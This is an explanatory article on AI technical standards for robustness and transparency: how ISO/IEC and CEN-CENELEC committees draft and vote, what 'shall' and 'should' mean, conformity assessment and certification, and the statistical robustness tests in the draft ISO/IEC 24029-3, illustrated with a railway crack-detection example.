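# Technical standards for the robustness and transparency of AI systems, and what they can support in certification and assurance

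## What is a technical standard, and what does it mean to conform to one?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, recommendations or definitions for repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. Familiar standards fix the dimensions of paper and of shipping containers. In recent years standards bodies have also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). Their subjects include robustness (roughly, whether a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change) and transparency (whether the people who need information about a system can get it). Developers cite these standards to customers, auditors check companies against some of them, and the European Union is relying on others to supply practical detail for its AI Act.

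"We follow the standard" is an imprecise claim, though. Some of these documents contain no requirements. Others govern a developer's internal procedures but set no level of performance for the AI system itself. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how standards bodies work and of their vocabulary, which gives ordinary words such as "may" fixed meanings.

### The committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the relevant international standards. Their members are national standards bodies. They share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee on AI is SC 42. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In Europe, the corresponding group is Joint Technical Committee 21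 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, reports that in July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 documents and had 48 under development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 under development. Their work overlaps on purpose, since JTC 21 considers international standards for adoption in Europe as well as writing its own, mainly to support EU legislation. Some of JTC 21's texts are meant to become harmonised standards, which carry a legal benefit under EU law. Its draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, was still among the 35 under development; "pr" marks a European standard that is not yet final.

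Only national bodies vote in SC 42. The European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status, which lets them comment and propose new projects. An individual expert normally takes part through a national "mirror" committee. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), India's mirror committee is LITD 30, which forms the country's opinion on each SC 42 draft.

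### From working draft to publication

The rules of procedure are in the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations. When a national body proposes a new standard, for example on robustness, the committee's participating members (the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part) normally have twelve weeks to vote on the proposal. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five members, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to it.

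Those experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft, collects comments for eight to sixteen weeks and has to respond to every one. Once the chair judges there is consensus, an enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote. If technical changes follow, a final draft usually goes out for a second vote, lasting six weeks. Each vote needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Nobody may make technical changes to the final draft after that, and publication follows within six weeks. The European process is similar, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national bodies.

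Readers of a draft standard should check which stage it had reached, because the text can still change a great deal after a committee draft but hardly at all after a final draft.

Consensus here means general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and the chair decides whether it exists. Consensus is a sensible way to get competitors and governments to accept a common text, but it is weak evidence that a test method works. The Directives provide for trials of a method in several laboratories, and pause the project's timeline while these run, but do not require them.

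Another weakness is that standards can be slow to develop and update. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though they can extend that deadline once by up to a year. A first edition can then stand for five years before the committee must review it. In the longest case, an engineer could be working from choices that experts made about nine years earlier.

The full procedure applies only to International Standards. Committees also publish technical specifications, often because a subject is still developing, and technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements. Both go through fewer stages. The letters in a document's number show its type.

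| Type | How the number begins | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | ISO/IEC | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical specification | ISO/IEC TS | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
| Technical report | ISO/IEC TR | No | Simple majority of participating members voting |

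These letters are easy to overlook, and a single series can mix types. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, Part 1 is a technical report and Part 2 is an International Standard, so a company that claims only to follow "ISO/IEC 24029" gives its customers little information. Even an International Standard, the top row of the table, can consist of guidance rather than requirements. The word "guidance" often appears in the title of such a standard, as it does in the pending ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight.

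### Shall, should, may and can

In a standard, the force of each sentence depends on its verb. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the convention European drafters use, which ISO/IEC drafters also follow. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. Newcomers can misread "may", because in everyday English it often means "might". According to an ANSI drafting guide, plain information generally goes in the present tense.

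Drafters also separate normative text from informative text. Normative text states what a user must, should or may do. Informative text gives background, examples and reasons, and nobody has to comply with it. Each annex is labelled normative or informative in its heading, and a table of test methods in an informative annex is not binding.

For example, a company might sell software that finds cracks in photographs of railway track, and an auditor might discover that the company never tested the software on noisy images.

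> *Version A:* The developer should test the system on noisy images, and the noise can be Gaussian.
>
> *Version B:* The developer shall test the system on at least 1,000 images with added Gaussian noise and shall record the proportion of cracks it finds.

Under version A the auditor has nothing to write down as a failure. The company passed over a recommendation and did not take up a possibility, and it was free to do both. Under version B the missing record is a nonconformity, and the company has to run the test or give up its claim. A document made up entirely of sentences like version A can still teach an engineer a lot, but no system can fail it, so "passing" carries no information. (A customer can change this by writing into a contract that the recommendations are compulsory. The requirement then comes from the contract.)

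Version B also has a flaw, because it sets no pass mark. A company whose software finds only four cracks in ten still conforms if it ran the test and recorded the result. Many requirements in AI standards are likely to have this form, because a committee writing for every industry has no good way to choose a pass mark. As Bisconti and Galisai point out, a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

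ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), better known as TR 24029-1, is an example of a published text with no requirements. According to its one-sentence scope, it "provides background about existing methods to assess the robustness of neural networks". It describes a six-step workflow, from stating robustness goals to deciding whether the system has met them. The steps are written in the present tense, as in "The process begins with a statement of the robustness goals." The workflow is reasonable, and a developer could honestly report having used it, but no one can certify conformity to it because the text sets no requirements that a system or developer could meet.

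### Who checks, and what they check

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. Its terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), and apply well beyond AI. ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence* cites an OECD figure that 80% of trade involves some form of testing, calibration, inspection or certification.

It matters who carries out an assessment. When the railway software company checks its own product, that is first-party assessment. When a railway operator checks the software before buying it, that is second-party assessment, because the operator has an interest as a user. Third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both. All three are legitimate. An independent body has no obvious motive to approve the product, but a careful first-party test can be more informative than a hasty third-party one.

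Testing means running a system under specified conditions, recording what happens and evaluating some aspect of it. An audit is a systematic examination of records, interviews and practices against a set of criteria, and is the usual way to assess how an organisation works. Certification is an independent third party's statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the certifiers and laboratories themselves and attests that they are competent and impartial.

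ISO plays none of these roles. It states that it does not perform certification or issue certificates, so "ISO-certified" can only mean that another body issued a certificate against an ISO text. A reader can then ask which body issued it and who accredited that body. The Global Accreditation Cooperation is now at the top of this chain of accreditation, having taken over from two international bodies, one for accrediting certifiers and one for accrediting laboratories.

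What the assessor looked at matters just as much. The 2020 edition of the vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2020) introduced the term "object of conformity assessment" for this. Three such objects are common in AI, and people often confuse them. The assessing body has a different rulebook for each, as set out in *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a presentation by the accreditation body PJLA.

A certificate can cover an organisation's management system: its policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and records. Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the best-known management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. If the railway software company holds such a certificate, an auditor has found that it has a working process for, among other things, deciding how to test its software. The certificate does not show what share of cracks the software finds.

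A product certificate covers the software. Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065 and need a scheme, which is a set of rules fixing which requirements apply, how to check them and what happens after certification. The rules for what happens after certification are difficult to set for AI. If a company retrains its model in March, its January certificate describes a system that is no longer on sale, and someone has to decide which changes require a new assessment. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to settle that in advance.

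The narrowest object is a single test result, which a laboratory produces under ISO/IEC 17025. Suppose the software classifies 4,860 of 5,000 test photographs correctly, or 97.2%. The 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way. If the customer's threshold is 97%, the measured rate is above it, but the true rate could well be below it. PJLA notes that a laboratory asked for a pass-or-fail verdict must apply a decision rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account. Here the software would pass under a lenient rule but not under a strict one. Under either rule, the result applies only to this version of the software and to photographs like these.

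A requirement also needs an agreed way of checking it. Without one, two honest auditors can assess the same system against the same requirement and reach opposite verdicts. For AI, an agreed method is often missing. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) treat standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification as separate layers beneath the law, and they found gaps when they applied the framework to real subjects. For AI incident reporting, for instance, most countries had neither systematic procedures nor a certification mechanism. Agarwal and Nene class ISO/IEC 24029-2, the International Standard on neural-network robustness, as an assessment procedure, so someone else still has to set the pass mark for what it measures.

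### Assurance

Assurance is broader than conformity. It means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, together with the work of producing the evidence. Conformity to a standard is one source of assurance. Others include field trials, incident records, knowledge of how operators use the system, and arguments about what could go wrong. Either can exist without the other. The railway software could meet every requirement of an undemanding standard and still miss cracks in wet weather, because the standard has no requirement about rain. It could also be very well tested by methods that no standard yet includes.

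ANSI writes that meeting ISO's management system standards can assure stakeholders that an organisation's goals "are appropriate and will be achieved". That claim seems too strong for AI. A well-run process makes a good result more likely, but a railway operator who wants to know about cracks still needs direct evidence about them.

### Paid access

Checking such claims from outside is difficult because ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards, including drafts, and sell most of the published texts. One reseller lists the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, at $195.58. That is a small expense for a large developer, but a university researcher who wanted to compare a dozen AI standards at that price would pay more than $2,300. The researcher also could not publish the full texts side by side, because the copyright notice forbids reproduction without written permission. Drafts are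 even harder to get. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, and Luxembourg's portal advertises "privileged access" to the committees' work as a benefit of joining the national commission, which has 28 delegates.

Resellers offer free samples. The sample of TR 24029-1 includes the definitions and the six-step workflow, but the detailed metrics and proof methods are only in the paid version. Sales help to fund the standards bodies, which is the usual defence of charging for these documents. Charging also means that journalists, civil society groups and members of the public can see that a company holds a certificate but cannot easily look up what it had to do to get one. Many of them rely on summaries, which can misstate a recommendation as a requirement by changing "should" to "must".

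## What do the standards mean by robustness?

ISO and IEC define robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This wording appears in TR 24029-1 and in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO (2025) prepared for national bodies to vote on. No finite test can show that a system meets the definition.

Suppose the railway company's crack-finding software works on small grey photographs, 100 pixels by 100, with 256 possible shades per pixel. There are 256^10,000 possible photographs, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so a test on 5,000 of them covers almost none. Passing every test therefore can't prove a claim about "any circumstances", although a single failure can disprove it.

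Engineers normally test a sample of conditions. If a bridge design holds at several loads, they infer that it will hold at the loads in between. This inference is riskier for neural networks, which learn from examples. The committee's original proposal for Part 2, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, explains why. A very small, specific change to an input can drastically change a network's output, and its performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others. Testing every input would be ideal, but either there are too many or nobody can list all the conditions of use.

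The definition is also impossible to satisfy literally. If mud covers the camera lens, no software will find cracks in the picture. "Any circumstances" is better read as a goal, which the standards narrow to three questions: which performance has to hold up, in which circumstances, and how much change is acceptable.

### Performance and robustness

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, an organised list of characteristics that a buyer or developer can use to write and check requirements. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, the equivalent list for ordinary software. The first edition came out in 2023, and the European version, ISO (2024), has the same text. National bodies finished voting on a draft second edition in March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) still has separate clauses for robustness and functional correctness.

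Robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability in this model, while functional correctness, roughly the accuracy of the results, belongs under functional suitability. The drafters had to change the usual definition of functional correctness because machine-learning systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, quotes this passage. The change is compatible with a definition of robustness that mentions "any circumstances", because a robust system has to maintain its level of performance, and that level can be well short of perfect.

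The draft of Part 3 builds on this separation. Performance measures how well the system does its task in typical conditions, and robustness is how that measurement changes when conditions become unusual. A system can therefore be good at one and poor at the other. If program A finds 95% of cracks in dry weather and 85% in rain, while program B finds 70% and 69%, program B is more robust, but program A is still the better one to use in the rain. A program that answered "no crack" to every photograph would find no cracks in any weather, so its performance would never drop. A report of a drop in performance should therefore include the starting level.

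Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, because researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on altered data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 track photographs show a crack. In dry weather the software misses 40 cracks and raises 60 false alarms, and in rain it misses 100 cracks and raises the same number of false alarms. The share of photographs it classifies correctly falls only from 99.0% to 98.4%, but the share of cracks it finds falls from 80% to 50%. A developer could honestly publish either figure, and Nolte and colleagues call for future research on "robustness hacking", the selection of a flattering metric.

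### Inside and outside the intended domain

The draft of Part 3 gives more detail than the other texts on what "circumstances" covers. It was not final when voting closed on 28 April 2026, a date listed in the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*.

The central idea in ISO's account of robustness is the domain, a chosen region of all the inputs a system could in theory receive. For a speech recogniser built for Germany, the intended domain is German as people speak it there. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within this domain. ISO gives as examples distant background voices, a poor microphone and a corrupted audio file. Technical terms borrowed from English also count, because they are now part of German but do not sound like most German words.

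Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically lie outside the domain. For the recogniser, one example is Austrian German, which has some words and pronunciations of its own. Testing on Austrian speakers helps an Austrian buyer know what to expect, though it does not make the recogniser a product for Austria. The developer can test one such variety, several, or every form of German spoken outside Germany.

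Familiar inputs also count as OOD when their proportions change. In another of the draft's examples, the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but a customer uses the system where 80% of speakers are men. If the recogniser gets 91% of words right for men and 95% for women, its overall score falls from 93% to 91.8%, even though it treats each speaker exactly as before.

The line between the two categories is blurred. The draft defines distribution-shift robustness (how well a model copes with data that differ statistically from its training data) in the subclause on in-domain assessment, but puts the example about male and female speakers under OOD. A bigger difficulty is that the developer chooses the intended domain, and a smaller domain makes a robustness claim easier to support but less useful to the customer. If the railway software company limits its domain to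 dry weather, for example, a crack missed in the rain no longer counts as an in-domain failure.

To address this, the draft requires an organisation that assesses robustness to define and record the intended domain and its relevant attributes. The organisation also has to record whether it is assessing in-domain or OOD robustness, and which alternative domains or unusual circumstances it considered. For example, a railway operator in a wet country could then at least see that the tests left out rain.

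A system can also be robust in this sense if it recognises strange input that it cannot handle and refers it to a person. For example, it might pass a photograph that is too muddy to judge to a human inspector. The assessor would then measure how reliably the software detects such photographs. Referral is a sensible way to handle a dirty lens, but the operator should ask how many photographs the inspector would have to look at.

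### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Once the domain is clear, someone has to decide what "maintaining performance" requires of the output. Parts 2 and 3 of the series use four properties for this. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide for developers from Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains the same four properties and provides the car and insulin pump examples below.

| Property | What the assessor checks | Example |
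|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way | A classifier that recognises a car still recognises it after a rotation of 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | The output changes only within set limits when the input changes | An insulin pump's dose stays within the manufacturer's recommended limits |
| Relevance | The parts of the input with the most influence on the output are acceptable grounds for it | Crack-finding software responds to the crack and not to a shadow on the rail |
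| Reachability | A system acting over many steps can, or cannot, get into a defined set of states | A warehouse robot never enters a walkway reserved for people |

Stability and sensitivity can be written as formulas. Let f(x) be the system's output for an input x, and let x′ be any version of x that the specified perturbation can produce. Stability, which suits classifiers because their output is a category, requires f(x′) = f(x). Sensitivity, which suits systems that output a number, requires |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable change. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so a system can satisfy either one and still be wrong. For example, the software's output is stable if it misses a crack in the original photograph and in every noisy copy of it.

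People do not always use the labels consistently. In one of AESIA's examples, a tester checks a program that detects false reports by picking equal numbers of true and false reports, replacing 5% of the words at random and studying how the program responds. AESIA classifies this as sensitivity, but its stated concern is that changing a few words could switch a report from one category to the other, which ISO would call a matter of stability. Readers of a test report should give more weight to what the tester compared than to the name of the property.

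A stability result is usually local, meaning that it holds around one tested input. Even if the classifier is shown to recognise one car after a small rotation, it may fail on the next photograph. A global property holds for all valid inputs. AESIA wants developers of high-risk systems to check both kinds of property, but concedes that global ones are harder to specify when individual features, such as single pixels, have no meaning of their own.

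Relevance is the hardest of the four to grade as pass or fail. Analysts use interpretability techniques to estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output, and a person judges whether that influence makes sense. ISO warns that each analysis is valid only for the input analysed, and that generalising from these subjective judgements amplifies the judge's bias. Two models can rely on different features and both be acceptable, so AESIA suggests that any comparison of models include a way to settle disagreements, such as a vote.

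Unlike stability and sensitivity, reachability involves inputs that depend on one another. Each action by the robot changes what it meets next, so the tester has to follow whole sequences of actions. A robot with five possible moves at each step has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. Sampling can miss the few that end in the walkway, and their probability is difficult to estimate. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the range of outputs is small enough.

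### How much should a general standard decide?

All these definitions leave details for the developer to specify. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the definitions leave too many. They also argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that an assessor has to ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that must stay steady. A video filter for children should have high precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some acceptable videos. A shop that wants to detect shoplifters may prefer high recall, so that it catches most of them, though with some false alerts. "Robustness to what" refers to the perturbations the system must withstand. Protection against deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter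 to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues name three "contextual drivers" that determine these choices. The first is the use case, which covers the field, the task and the environment in which the system will work. The second is the data. Blur and bad weather affect images, typing errors affect text, and small or poor datasets limit what a model can learn. The third is the model itself, because design choices affect its weaknesses. For example, batch normalisation, a training technique, has improved accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack.

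Two published studies of medical image classifiers, both using convolutional neural networks, illustrate the point. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers tested it against six types of adversarial attack (deliberate, often barely visible changes to an image), each at three strengths. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States to see whether it would work on a different population. Both groups used the same metric to compare how well the classifier separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change, but the tests had almost nothing else in common.

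The comparison shows that "robust" can refer to very different evidence even within medical imaging. It is weaker evidence that context determines which test is used. A hospital could reasonably want both kinds of evidence about both classifiers, and the kidney cancer study also used training and test slides from different sources. The researchers' interests may explain part of the difference.

From this analysis, Tamponi and colleagues conclude that horizontal standards, which apply across all sectors, risk being too vague to use and so encouraging superficial compliance. They describe TR 24029-1 as highly generic, and they doubted that Part 3 alone would be specific enough. They also object that the series covers only neural networks. They propose instead that horizontal standards set the principles and vocabulary, while standards for each field list the relevant perturbations and their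 causes. The European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which developers could propose additions.

One reasonable reply is that a general standard can leave the pass mark open and still require the developer to find out how much rain a railway camera will be exposed to, and to record and defend the answer. The draft of Part 3, dated a month after their paper, requires developers to specify the perturbations and the expected behaviour, and to set thresholds in advance and justify them. Sector committees can then add detail. BSI posted a proposal for a general standard on AI trustworthiness, with criteria that sector standards could adopt, adapt or add to. Some specific standards already exist. The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, lists IEEE 3129-2023, which covers only image recognition services.

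The reply answers part of the objection, since a fixed procedure at least forces a developer to make choices openly. But one company could justify a permitted drop of 2 percentage points and a competitor 15, with both following the procedure correctly, so a customer could not treat their conformity claims as equivalent. The approach depends on a reader who knows enough about railways to reject a poor justification. In fields where few readers have comparable expertise, Tamponi and colleagues are probably right that sector standards have to supply the values.

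### Are attacks a matter of robustness or of cybersecurity?

Committees also disagree about what robustness covers. The hardest case is the adversarial example, an input with a slight change that makes a model give a wrong answer. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes resistance to adversarial examples as part of in-domain robustness. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for enquiry in May 2026 and treats the same inputs as a cybersecurity threat. It has clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to such attacks. It also has clauses on testing for them, which cover what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

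ISO's robustness draft describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause incorrect response", which implies an attacker. Oddly, the definition in the cybersecurity draft does not imply one. It requires only a small perturbation that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour, so a splash of mud could satisfy it.

Much of the split comes from European law. Nolte and colleagues compared the AI Act with the machine-learning literature and found that the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by intent. Its robustness requirement covers unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore corresponds mostly to cybersecurity in the Act. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and the Commission's 2020 white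 paper both included resilience to attack under robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act, though one of the Act's recitals still has the older usage.

Nolte and colleagues call the division between robustness and cybersecurity artificial because it conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers threats with both intentional and unintentional causes. Certification under that Act can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Whether a problem is classed as robustness or cybersecurity may also affect how much a developer has to do. The AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, which Nolte and colleagues read as a slightly stricter standard for robustness.

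AESIA takes a middle position, in which cybersecurity contributes to robustness by protecting the system from adversarial attacks. A dedicated European standard might settle the boundary between the two, but it is at an early stage. In December 2025 AESIA expected prEN 18229-2 to become the foundational standard for accuracy and robustness. The entry for that draft from DIN, the German standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the abstract describes transparency. Robustness seems to have moved to a new Part 5, which another DIN entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists as started on 4 August 2026.

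The danger for a customer is that two teams each assume the other has done the adversarial testing, and neither has. Reports need separate results for random noise and deliberate attacks, whichever heading they appear under. Tests with random noise show how the software copes with typical disturbances, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one. Software that fails on 1% of randomly altered photographs might fail on most of them when an attacker chooses the alterations.

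### What a robustness statement has to name

"Our software is robust" tells a railway operator almost nothing. A meaningful statement has to name at least a metric, a domain, the perturbations and a threshold. Tamponi and colleagues cite a similar analysis by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between targets, modifiers, domains and tolerance thresholds. The company could write:

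> The software finds 92% of the cracks in daylight photographs of dry track. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 grey levels lowers that share by no more than 3 percentage points.

The metric is the share of cracks found, which starts at 92%. The domain is daylight photographs of dry track, the perturbation is Gaussian noise up to a stated strength, and the threshold is 3 percentage points. If the company left out the metric, it could switch to overall accuracy, which barely changes when cracks are rare. Without the domain, the operator might assume the result also applied to wet track. Without the type and strength of the perturbation, nobody could repeat the test, and without the threshold, no result would count as a failure. With all four included, a repeat test could show the statement to be false. If the operator repeats the test and the share falls to 85%, the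 company has to withdraw the statement.

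## How do the standards test robustness statistically?

The railway company needs a test to back up its statement about noise. ISO (2021) sorts the possible tests into three groups in TR 24029-1, the overview that opens the series. Statistical methods run the system on chosen datasets and produce measurements that another tester can reproduce. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds across a whole domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so two teams can reach different results with the same system.

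Each group of methods suits different questions. A statistical test could measure how many more cracks the railway software misses in fog. A proof could establish whether brightening a particular photograph by up to 5 grey levels can ever change the software's answer. A field trial could show whether track inspectors find the alerts useful. ISO expects evaluators to combine methods because each one covers only part of robustness. Statistical methods are the most common.

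An evaluator who uses them has to settle four things: the test data, the settings of the model, the metrics and a way to decide whether the result is good enough. No general method exists for judging whether test data are relevant, so ISO leaves that largely to people. It gives more help with metrics. In the earlier example with 200 cracks among 10,000 photographs, rain hardly affected the software's accuracy although it missed many more cracks. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of cracks found and the share of sound track correctly passed, shows the loss clearly, falling from 89.7% to 74.7%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

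> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 for perfect predictions and is close to 0 for guesswork. Here it falls from 0.76 to 0.55. ISO warns that no single metric is informative enough and favours analysing the full table of counts, known as a confusion matrix.

### The draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft dated 8 December 2025, is meant to set requirements for statistical testing. Greece's standards body invited public comments on the draft from 2 February to 27 March 2026. ISO's project page lists no final text, so the requirements could still change before publication.

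The draft covers each stage of a neural network's life, from the first plans to retirement, and separates what a developer must do at that stage from what is only recommended.

| Stage | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them | Describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations, with reasons |
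| Design and development | Describe the data; set any missing thresholds, and new ones for new risks | |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the test data independent of the training data |
| Deployment | Allow for changes in arithmetic when assessing the move to new hardware or software | Check that the move has not taken results past the thresholds |
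| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and test again with the same thresholds | |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests; document how the network and its domain have changed | Use datasets that represent current use |
| Retirement | | Carry out a final assessment |

ISO recommends finding the relevant perturbations by breaking down the intended domain. Because its cameras run outdoors all year, the railway company would list rain, fog, snow and low sun, and describe how severe each can get. Later it can also identify perturbations from failures it observes. If inspectors report that the system missed cracks beside freshly painted markings, paint becomes a new perturbation and needs its own threshold.

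Setting thresholds early is meant to stop a developer from choosing a pass mark to fit the result. However, a developer with no threshold at inception can set one during development, taking into account a baseline evaluation of the model. This is reasonable because a team may not know at the start what any model can achieve, but it also lets the team see how its own model performs before deciding how much performance the model may lose. The developer has to document its reasons, but the draft does not require it to show the threshold to anyone outside the organization before the test.

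The deployment stage covers changes in results that can occur when software is moved to the device that will run it. The company might develop its software on a large server and then install a version with less precise numbers in a trackside camera. Rounding inside the network could lower a crack score from 0.501 to 0.499. If the software reports a crack at 0.5 or above, it would no longer report this one, even though the photograph is the same.

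Testing continues once the system is in operation, and the developer decides how often based on its risk assessment. When a network keeps learning after its release, ISO requires tests on both the new data and the old. For example, learning from new photographs of wet track might make the railway software better in the rain but worse on dry track, and a test on recent photographs alone could miss the decline. Repeated testing also takes work, because somebody has to establish which of this month's photographs really show cracks before anyone can calculate how many of those cracks the software finds.

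### Measures that give a pass or fail

The simplest measure in the draft is the performance drop. The tester applies the same metric under normal and abnormal conditions and subtracts:

> drop = performance on normal data − performance on abnormal data

If the drop is lower than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. ISO considers the method especially useful for conditions outside the intended domain. The method requires a metric that suits the task, and ISO refers developers to other standards for choosing one, but some of these are unfinished. The published edition of ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers only classification. ISO's project list showed a broader edition, with regression, clustering and recommendation, at the enquiry stage, and ISO/IEC 23282, the standard for language tasks, at the committee stage. A developer whose system predicts a number would therefore have to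 rely on a draft or on TR 24029-1, which lists metrics such as the root mean square error.

A targeted test checks individual responses. The tester models a disturbance, applies it to many inputs, specifies how the system should respond and counts the failures. The system passes if its failure rate is below the threshold. The example in the draft is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add random web addresses to social media posts, and check that the output stays the same. For software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the score for "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount. Some of these tests only compare two outputs, so the tester does not need to know the correct answers and can repeat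 the tests more easily when the system is in operation.

The same system can pass on one measure and fail on the other. Suppose the railway software classifies 950 of 1,000 clear photographs correctly. When the tester adds artificial fog to the same photographs, 50 correct answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy drops by 4 percentage points, from 95% to 91%, but the answer changes on 60 photographs, so the failure rate in a stability test is 6%. If the limits are a 5-point drop in accuracy and a 5% failure rate, the software passes the accuracy test and fails the stability test.

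Both measures work best for disturbances that are common enough to appear in a test. For rare failures the draft turns to statistical reliability engineering, which estimates the probability that a perturbation will violate a robustness property. The system passes if the estimate is below a critical probability that the developer set beforehand. A failure that affects one in a million foggy versions of a photograph would take about a million random versions to find. A technique known as multi-level splitting gets there in steps. The tester keeps the tenth of the versions that come closest to changing the answer, generates new versions near them and repeats the process. If it takes six such steps to reach a failure, the estimated probability is

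> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

and a few thousand versions per step may be enough. The estimate still depends on how the tester generates fog. If the simulator rarely produces dense fog, failures in dense fog will look rare.

ISO puts two measures of a network's uncertainty under the same heading. Shannon entropy is low when the network gives nearly all its probability to one answer. A split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a split of 60% to 40% has 0.97. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network over many runs and measures how much the answers vary. This takes a lot of computing. According to the draft, low values of either measure suggest robustness. They are weak evidence on their own, because a network can be confident and wrong. For example, a network that gives a 99% probability that a cracked rail is sound has very low entropy.

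### Measures for comparing models

Separability methods estimate the smallest perturbation that would change a network's decision. One way to understand the draft's approach is to call the gap between the scores of the chosen category and the runner-up m, and the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the photograph being classified L. No perturbation smaller than m/L can change the decision. With a gap of 0.6 and a rate of 0.05 per grey level, the network could withstand any change of less than 12 grey levels.

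L, called a local Lipschitz constant, is hard to find. The tester samples slopes near the photograph and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope. If that estimate is too low, the figure of 12 is too high.

Curvature analysis depends on the hypothesis that realistic data occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible data. Most random arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static rather than realistic photographs. The network's outputs also form a surface, and according to the draft, the network is more robust when that surface is simpler and less curved, as long as the hypothesis holds.

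ISO recommends that developers use separability and curvature to compare models, not to assess a single model in absolute terms. This is sensible for curvature, because a value of 0.3 does not obviously translate into a number of missed cracks. The recommendation uses "should", so a company that advertised a pass on curvature alone would be ignoring advice but not breaching that provision.

| Measure | What the tester calculates | Use in the draft |
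|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in a metric between normal and abnormal data | Pass or fail |
| Targeted test | The share of test cases in which the system does not respond as specified | Pass or fail |
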